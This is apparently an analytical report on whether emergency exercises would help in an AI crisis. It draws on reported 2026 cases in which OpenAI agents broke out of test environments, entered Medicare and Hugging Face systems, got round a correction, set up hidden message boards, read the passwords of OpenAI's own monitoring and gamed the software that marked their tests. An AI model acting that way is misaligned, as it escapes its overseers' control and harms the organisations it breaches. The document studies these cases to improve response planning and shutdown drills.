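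Exercise Socrates passes this test, which is a reason not to apply Clarke's argument too widely. A reader of Manchester's draft in February 2017 could have suspected that its numbers were a fantasy, and only a realistic attempt to use them could have shown whether they were. Officials may also have good reason to plan for a disaster that nobody has experienced, as long as they admit which parts of the plan are guesses.

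A plan for a very specific event may also not fit the emergency that happens. In *Relevant Research Assessment Concerning Pilot Response to Unexpected Events*, a research review for the US Federal Aviation Administration, Hancock, Cruit and colleagues (2022) argue that pilots can't rely only on checklists that match each problem to a response, because advanced aircraft can get into too many states for anyone to list. Manchester's casualty numbers avoided much of this difficulty, since they could apply to a bus crash as well as a bomb. If planners guess wrong about the emergency, a plan that says who will receive patients, pay for supplies or speak to other services should work better than one that specifies the response to a particular event.

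### Correction and authority

Finding a fault in a plan helps only if the people who noticed it report it, someone with power over the plan corrects it, the people on duty know about the correction, and someone is willing and allowed to use the new plan. If, for illustration, each of these five steps, including noticing the fault, had an 80% chance of success, all five would succeed about a third of the time (0.8⁵). An organisation that is fairly good at every step can therefore still waste most of what it learns. Doubling the number of exercises would mainly improve the chance of noticing faults.

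Efforts to correct faults failed at different steps. In Manchester and Kamaishi, people reported faults that nobody corrected in time. In Boston, planners corrected the marathon's communications plan, but some of the services on duty didn't know about the change. American health officials needed other departments to agree to a correction, whereas South Korea's laboratory staff could add a test on their own.

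Authority also matters during the emergency. The ambulance service in Manchester had the authority to send its own ambulances according to the draft distribution plan, which made the draft easier to rely on. The force duty officer had the authority to tell the other services about Operation Plato but, by his own account, chose not to. An exercise that requires the officer to call a fire commander with this news would show whether people are willing to follow that part of the plan.

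Tabletop exercises often avoid the question of who has the authority to decide. *Training to improve emergency management decision-making* describes a study of 31 American tabletops on public health threats. The study recommended building tabletops around problems instead of scenarios and forcing participants to make particular decisions within a set time. A participant who says "we would consult the department" has not tested anything. Asking who would ring whom, and what that person could approve without further permission, takes a few more minutes and may show that nobody in the room can authorise the plan.

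A correction to a plan, such as Yoseftal hospital's new blood forms, should last longer than a practised skill. But plans go out of date as hospitals close wards, telephone numbers change and new dangers appear, so someone has to check them. New staff also have to learn that the plans exist.

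## Which benefits would carry over to an AI crisis

The exercises with the best evidence of benefit rehearsed something close to what later happened. Manchester's ambulance controllers had practised sharing out the casualties of a bombing, and Southmead's midwives had practised freeing a baby's stuck shoulder, which they later had to do on the ward. An AI crisis is harder to rehearse because few people have seen one, but two events in 2026 were similar enough to one to be useful.

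In June an AI agent (a system that carries out a series of computer actions by itself) opened non-public files on a website belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. In July other agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. All the agents belonged to OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, whose staff had not intended either break-in. Nobody was hurt, and both incidents were small compared with a bombing or a pandemic, but people still had to notice that something was wrong, work out whose system was responsible, warn others and stop it.

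### Who noticed the attack on Hugging Face

The attack ran from 11 to 13 July, and Hugging Face detected it without outside help. According to the company's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, software that uses a language model to sort security alerts flagged the intrusion. The company shut the intruder out, hired outside specialists and reported the attack to law enforcement. It could tell that a large group of agents had carried out the attack, but not which AI model powered them.

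OpenAI had more information and still took until 20 July to realise that the agents were its own. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, the agents were taking cybersecurity tests in an environment meant to be cut off from the internet. A monitoring tool flagged them on 27 June. Staff traced the activity to one of the tests, and the people on call advised that there was no need to stop it.

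On 5 July, after an internal server crashed, staff found that agents had taken control of it. They took the server offline, cancelled the agents' passwords, reported the flaw to the software's maker, and restarted the tests on 7 July. Just after midnight, the agents were back on the internet by another route. The agents had also been leaving each other messages on the server, but the people leading the response had not understood what this meant.

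OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, the day after the disclosure, but only as a customer worried about its own data. Two days later, another alert led OpenAI's investigators to a store of files the agents had kept. On 20 July they found Hugging Face passwords in it and contacted the company again. Hugging Face had already cancelled two of those passwords and found the name of an OpenAI server in its own investigation. OpenAI told the public the next day.

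Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes a failure to notice and act on several warnings. OpenAI concedes that some early signals could have prompted a faster response. Each alert probably looked like an ordinary fault at the time, and the connection between them is much easier to see in hindsight.

OpenAI already had an "AI Safety Incident Response Plan", but it doesn't say whether staff followed the plan in July, and its account of the response mentions no earlier exercise. Hugging Face doesn't credit one either. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) spent six days at OpenAI on behalf of METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, but *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* covers what the agents did, so it doesn't answer these questions. According to Greenblatt's (2026) summary, OpenAI set the period under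 review as 7 to 13 July, which ended six days before the alert that led OpenAI to discover what had happened.

The day of the week also matters. The alerts of 27 June, 5 July and 19 July all came on weekends, and the attack began on a Saturday. An exercise on a weekday afternoon with the senior managers present would not have tested the people who had to decide whether to stop the agents.

### How Australia found out

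The Australian case was much slower. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs it from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that the government tabled in parliament. OpenAI found the breach while reviewing old records of its agents' activity. It then emailed an address that Services Australia, which runs Medicare, had set up for cybersecurity tip-offs from the public. The table divides the delay into four parts.

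| Stage | Dates in 2026 | Length | What could have shortened it |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI had not noticed the breach | 19 June to 12 August at the latest | Up to 54 days | Monitoring agents while they work |
| OpenAI knew but had not told Australia | 12 August to 10 September | At least 29 days | A rule to give notice before the facts are complete |
| The email sat unread | 10 to 11 September | About 36 hours | An address that someone watches all the time |
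| Services Australia knew but the prime minister's office did not | 11 to 19 September | About 8 days | An agreed list of whom to tell |

Better contacts between OpenAI and the Australian government could have removed roughly the last nine days of a delay of about 92 days. Most of the rest came from OpenAI first not looking into the problem and then not reporting it.

Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told a parliamentary inquiry in Sydney on 6 October that the company had stayed silent because it wanted to understand more of the facts first, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. He also agreed that the breach might never have come to light without the email, since Services Australia had not detected it. KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’* reports him saying that staff chose the address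 because they thought of the breach as a technical matter and looked for technical people to tell.

Kwon mentioned no earlier exercise in the published reports of the hearing, and the emails described by Information Age show officials working out whom to inform as they went along. These cases therefore can't show that exercises help in an AI crisis, but they can show which tasks went badly. Exercises from other fields give some idea of whether practice would have improved those tasks.

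### Exercises that have simulated AI crises

Governments had begun to rehearse AI incidents two years earlier. In June 2024 the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) held a four-hour tabletop exercise at a Microsoft office in Virginia, where more than 50 specialists from government and industry discussed a security incident involving an AI system. A second exercise, set in the financial sector, followed that September in San Francisco. CISA used both exercises to write a playbook, published in January 2025, on how companies and agencies should voluntarily share information about such incidents.

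In 2025 RAND, the research organisation behind the no-notice hospital exercise, wrote up a tabletop exercise in which participants played senior American officials facing a wave of cyberattacks. The players didn't know whether a hostile state, a terrorist group or an AI system was responsible. The AI Futures Project, a small American research group, runs a game about the race to build more capable AI in which some people play governments and companies and somebody plays the AI systems. Most disaster exercises have no such role because a hazard like an earthquake doesn't respond to what rescuers do, but an AI system might, which makes the role valuable here.

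By October 2026, executives at OpenAI, Anthropic and other developers were working through scenarios in which AI shuts down banks, the internet or the power supply, according to an Axios report that Ya Libnan reprinted as *AI companies plot "the day after"* (2026). OpenAI confirmed that its teams discuss a range of scenarios and said it doesn't regard them as inevitable. Anthropic declined to comment. The planning seems to be mainly about politics, especially how to educate members of Congress before they legislate in a hurry. Tom's Hardware's *Top AI labs reportedly planning for catastrophic AI event fallout* has the same emphasis. Preparing for congressional hearings is a different task from preparing on-call engineers to respond to an alarm.

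None of these organisers has published an evaluation that compares participants with non-participants or follows participants into a real incident. On Kirkpatrick's scale, lessons drawn from the participants' discussion count as reaction and perhaps learning. CISA's playbook is better evidence because responders could later use it. But neither Hugging Face nor OpenAI credits the playbook in describing what its staff did in July.

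Security professionals make a similar complaint about ordinary cyber tabletops. Brian Donohue, a security researcher interviewed in Hurley's *How to get your tabletop exercise started*, said that people often hold them because they have heard it is a good idea, and end up "playing infosec Dungeons and Dragons". One of the guides Hurley describes advises organisers to set measures of success in advance, such as response time and whether staff alerted the right people. OpenAI would have failed on response time in July 2026, and both sides would have failed to alert the right people in Australia that year.

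### How an AI crisis differs from the earlier cases

An AI crisis may be hard to recognise when it begins. Everybody in the Alpha tent in Boston knew within seconds that something terrible had happened, but OpenAI's staff received three alerts in three weeks before they understood what was happening, and nobody found the Medicare breach for nearly two months. Information Age reported that by early October OpenAI had notified more than 100 organisations of incidents in which its agents had done things nobody intended. The company was still checking activity back to November 2025, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches*. An epidemic is the closest of the earlier cases, because it also spreads before anyone identifies it.

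Some AI incidents move quickly throughout, but not all do. On 19 July, OpenAI's alert came at 12:03 pm UTC, and at 4:48 pm an agent was still able to create an administrator's account for itself. A meeting of senior people that convened only that evening would have been too late. Hugging Face had to reconstruct more than 17,000 recorded events, which it did in hours using AI, and it estimated that the work would usually have taken days. By contrast, after the Medicare agent did its work in about an hour, nothing further happened for weeks, as far as anyone has reported.

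*Private ownership.* A city can send its own ambulances where it likes, but Hugging Face could protect only its own systems because OpenAI owned the agents, the computers they ran on and the records of what they had done. Outsiders also depend on the company's cooperation to find out what happened. According to The Decoder, METR says a full independent investigation of such an incident could take weeks or months and would need deep access, though a narrower one could establish basic facts sooner.

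*Authority to shut the system down is not settled.* Boston's commanders were familiar with the question of who closes a road, but after July OpenAI was still writing down who could decide to pause or end its own agents' work. Authority was even less settled outside the company. Politicians in both American parties supported a compulsory "kill switch" for advanced AI, according to the Axios report, but it remained a proposal, and experts doubted that anyone could turn off every AI system. In Australia, companies had been free to decide whether to tell the victim of a breach, as OpenAI and Anthropic both acknowledged to parliament, according to Reuters' *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach*.

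An AI system may find a response plan in its training data or on a server it can reach, and act on it. There is good evidence from 2026 that agents got round a correction, but none that they studied how people would respond. Staff closed the agents' improvised message board on 5 July, and by 8 July agents had built another in a different way. OpenAI notes that it had trained the model behind these agents while they could still use the first board. By 19 July, agents had also read stored passwords for OpenAI's own security monitoring. However, OpenAI found little sign that agents had tried to deceive human reviewers, as opposed to the software that marked their tests. Human attackers can also study how people would respond, which is why police forces don't publish everything they plan to do.

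### What practice would and wouldn't have taught

Most of what Hugging Face did in the first days of its response was ordinary security work. Its staff closed the holes, rebuilt the affected machines, cancelled passwords and asked users to check their accounts. People who have done this after a human break-in can do it after an AI one, and they get regular practice, since companies suffer break-ins far more often than cities suffer bombings. This is the best argument that familiarity will transfer, because AI incidents so far have mostly been computer break-ins carried out by an AI instead of a person.

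The same experience can also mislead. OpenAI's response on 5 and 6 July was competent by the standards of a normal intrusion. Staff found the compromised server, repaired it, warned its maker and went back to work. A software flaw stays fixed once repaired, but the response didn't account for the agents, which were still trying to solve the same tests, some of them probably impossible to solve as intended, and would look for another way out. The staff may well not have rehearsed this routine, so it isn't a case of training gone wrong, but an exercise built on ordinary break-ins would have taught them the same response. The Australian notice shows a milder version of the same mistake. Someone classed the breach as a technical matter, for which the usual procedure is to write to the security team.

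In experiments, airline pilots also often struggled when an emergency they knew from training occurred in an unfamiliar form. Organisers could therefore give the same early signs a different cause in each session. Strange network traffic might come from an AI agent in one session, a criminal in another and an engineer's mistake in a third, and participants would have to find out which. Calling the exercise "rogue AI response" would reveal the cause, which is the hardest part to work out.

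Practice would probably help most with deciding to stop an experiment on thin evidence. OpenAI now expects staff to pause the activity behind a serious alert if they can't establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. Even staff who agree with this rule will find it hard to follow at three in the morning when a colleague's two-week experiment is at stake, partly because most pauses may be unnecessary. Suppose monitoring raises 500 serious alerts a year, of which ten are real, and staff can clear 90% of the false ones within half an hour. They would clear 441 of the 490 false alarms and pause work for the other 49 and the ten real alerts, so about five in six pauses would be unnecessary.

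People who aren't used to frequent false alarms may start to explain alerts away after the third wasted night. Drills can get them used to pausing work, and get managers used to not complaining about it. But drills could also do harm if the alarm always turns out to be real, because staff would learn to expect more certainty than they will have. Some drills should therefore end with a false alarm, and whoever paused the work should still be thanked.

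Hugging Face also met an obstacle that a discussion would probably not have revealed. Its investigators first tried to analyse the attack with commercial AI models, but the providers' safety filters blocked them because the attackers' commands looked like an attack. They switched to an openly available model that they could run on their own computers, and Hugging Face now advises other companies to choose and check such a model in advance. In a tabletop exercise, a participant would have said "we'll analyse the logs with AI" without discovering the problem. Somebody who had to feed real logs into the tool would have found it in an afternoon, just as hospital staff find out about the missing key only if they have to open the cupboard.

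### Whom to call

The two companies already had a working relationship in July because OpenAI was a customer, and OpenAI used it within a day of the disclosure. The conversation on 17 July didn't solve anything because OpenAI was asking whether it was a victim. The one on 20 July succeeded because OpenAI's staff now had a list of passwords to compare. The relationship helped greatly once somebody had the right question, but it did little to produce that question, so closer ties alone would probably not have been enough.

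Personal contact at the highest level made no difference in Australia. Richard Marles, the deputy prime minister, met Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, about a week before the formal notice, according to the news aggregator HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*. OpenAI's security team had already recorded the breach. Either Altman knew about it and didn't mention it, or he hadn't been told, in which case closer ties between OpenAI and Canberra would not have helped. The liaison officers in Manchester also knew each other, but either lacked the information or did not pass it on.

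A company that has to notify more than 100 organisations, most of which it will never have dealt with, also can't rely on friendships. A staffed telephone number for each organisation works even on weekends and between strangers. Exercises that let the people on duty meet are easier to justify for the few organisations that would certainly matter, such as the main cloud companies, other AI developers and the national cybersecurity agency. These organisations compete with or regulate each other, so they have fewer ordinary occasions to cooperate than a city's police and fire services do.

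Relationships carry two particular risks in an AI crisis. One is that a message may not come from the person it appears to come from. By 12 July the agents had obtained working access keys to Hugging Face's internal messaging system. That doesn't mean they read or sent any messages, but a team should not discuss how to remove an intruder where the intruder may be able to read the discussion. A familiar voice on the phone isn't much of a safeguard either, because software can now imitate it.

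The other risk is that officials who know a developer's staff well, but understand the technology less than the staff do, will defer to an assurance that everything is under control. Okawa's teachers listened to a neighbour who was sure of himself. The risk of deference is a reason to include people in the exercise whose job is to doubt the developer, such as outside evaluators, and to give them the logs.

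Backup communications should transfer most reliably, because responders need them almost regardless of what caused the emergency. An aircraft impact knocked out the loudspeakers at the World Trade Center, and a power cut did the same at the school in Kamaishi. An AI system that disables a network, or makes people distrust it, leaves responders with the same problem. Telephones on a separate network, printed lists of numbers and a meeting place are cheap, and a drill in which everyone has to use them for an hour will show which numbers are out of date.

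### Which plans to test

The clearest improvement of 2026 came after the two breaches, when OpenAI began to monitor its agents as they worked and decided to notify victims even before it understood what had happened. About a week before the Sydney hearing, it found another intrusion, into a New South Wales government system, and told the state government within 48 hours. The same step had taken 83 days for Medicare. Both changes came at once, so this one case can't separate their effects, but the table of delays suggests that both were necessary. With monitoring but without the new rule, victims could still have gone a month without being told.

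That correction followed a real emergency, as Boston's did after the hot marathon of 2012. An exercise might have produced it sooner. In a tabletop exercise in the spring of 2026, OpenAI's staff could have been asked whom they would tell, and when, if an agent entered a foreign government's website. Somebody would probably have noticed that there was no answer. The company might still not have written the rule, since Manchester's police had a year to act on a similar finding and did not. Kwon told the hearing that OpenAI had been trying to invent its own standard for notices and should have consulted more people. The Australian government has since accepted a review's recommendation that companies be required to report such breaches.

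OpenAI also claims that its present monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents reached Hugging Face. This may be true, but the company worked it out after it knew what the monitoring had to find. The alert would also have gone to people who had judged a similar warning harmless in June. A surprise test in which a harmless agent behaves suspiciously would be much better evidence.

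As in other emergencies, plans organized around functions are the most likely to work in a surprise. They specify who may stop the agents, who tells the victims, who speaks to the government, and who takes over if that person is asleep. These assignments are the same whether the agents are stealing test solutions or interfering with a power grid. The companies' scenarios are narrower because they assume an obvious event, either a blackout or a banking collapse, but neither incident in 2026 was obvious. The Crimson Contagion exercise likewise skipped the start of its outbreak.

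One objection to testing such plans widely is that each additional participant may put the details in an email, which an AI system with access could read. A leak would most weaken the plan for noticing deception. Auguste Kerckhoffs's principle in cryptography is that a cipher system should remain secure even when the enemy knows everything about it except the key. A shutdown plan can follow the same principle if its steps are common knowledge but the code words, the backup numbers and the locations of decoy files that set off an alarm stay on paper with a few people. A plan that works only while the AI system doesn't know about it is a poor plan anyway, and keeping it too secret to rehearse would leave its other faults undiscovered.

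### A shutdown order that crosses three organisations

Suppose a developer runs its model on computers rented from a cloud provider. At 2 am on a Sunday, monitoring software flags agents that seem to be breaking into a power company's network. The agents have obtained an administrator's password for some of the rented machines, so the developer can't be sure its command to stop will work there and needs the provider to cut those machines off. Somebody also has to warn the power company and find out whether the agents have copied themselves to another provider's machines, and only a government is likely to be able to reach everyone. The times below are invented but plausible.

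| Step | Nothing agreed beforehand | Tested plan |
|---|---|---|
| The engineer on call confirms the alarm or stops trying to rule it out | 120 minutes | 30 minutes |
| Someone with authority at the developer orders the shutdown | 90 minutes | 10 minutes |
| The provider checks that the request is genuine | 120 minutes | 10 minutes |
| The provider cuts off the machines | 60 minutes | 30 minutes |
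| The government reaches the power company and other providers | 240 minutes | 60 minutes |
| Total | 10 hours 30 minutes | 2 hours 20 minutes |

For comparison, OpenAI's agents were still extending their access four and three-quarter hours after the alert on 19 July. The unprepared organisations would take more than twice as long, and the prepared ones about half as long. The prepared time falls to 100 minutes if the developer calls the government and the provider at the same time, instead of waiting for the provider to finish. Making both calls at once takes no extra resources, but people rarely think of it unless they have seen the delay laid out.

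The provider's check offers the biggest proportional saving, but people tend to skip it in a quick discussion. A provider can't obey every urgent email from a customer. The agents hold a valid password and could send a message in the developer's name, perhaps asking the provider to shut off the monitoring. A forged order could also take down another customer's service, such as a hospital's. So the provider's night staff should call back on a number agreed in advance and ask for a code word. Knowing someone at the provider would help with this only if that person were on duty at 2 am on a Sunday. A written procedure works whoever is on duty, as long as the night staff have heard of it, and a drill can teach them about it.

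The authority to order a shutdown is a harder problem, because the example assumes that the developer wants to stop. If the developer insists that it has the agents under control and the government disagrees, exercises won't give the government a legal power it lacks. Reuters reports that Australia's planned regulator would oversee security, evaluate models and impose penalties, but its list of powers doesn't include ordering a running system to stop. The cloud provider may be the quickest route, since cloud contracts commonly allow it to suspend a customer who endangers others, but its managers would be reluctant to cut off a large customer just because an official asked. A tabletop exercise is a good way to expose these problems, provided the facilitator doesn't accept "we would order them to shut it down" as an answer and asks who signs the order, under which law, and what happens when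 the company's lawyer says no.

It can also be hard to tell when a shutdown is complete. OpenAI's staff reported on 23 July that they had shut down all work involving the family of models behind most of the attack. Six days later they found and stopped another version that had been running with little traffic. OpenAI controlled all of these copies. Copies on a stranger's computer would be much harder to find, and nobody can recall a model once its developer has published it for anyone to download. Tom's Hardware also mentions a case in which a kill switch failed to stop an agent. An exercise that ends when a manager announces the shutdown would not prepare responders for these problems.

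A better design is a drill in which the three organisations shut down a live but harmless test model at a time only the organisers know. They would time each step and then count the copies still running. The drill would probably be easier than a real shutdown, since a harmless model stays on the machines where its developer puts it. Organisers could correct for that by having a few engineers play the system, with permission to move copies to machines the responders haven't been told about and to send the provider a forged order cancelling the shutdown.
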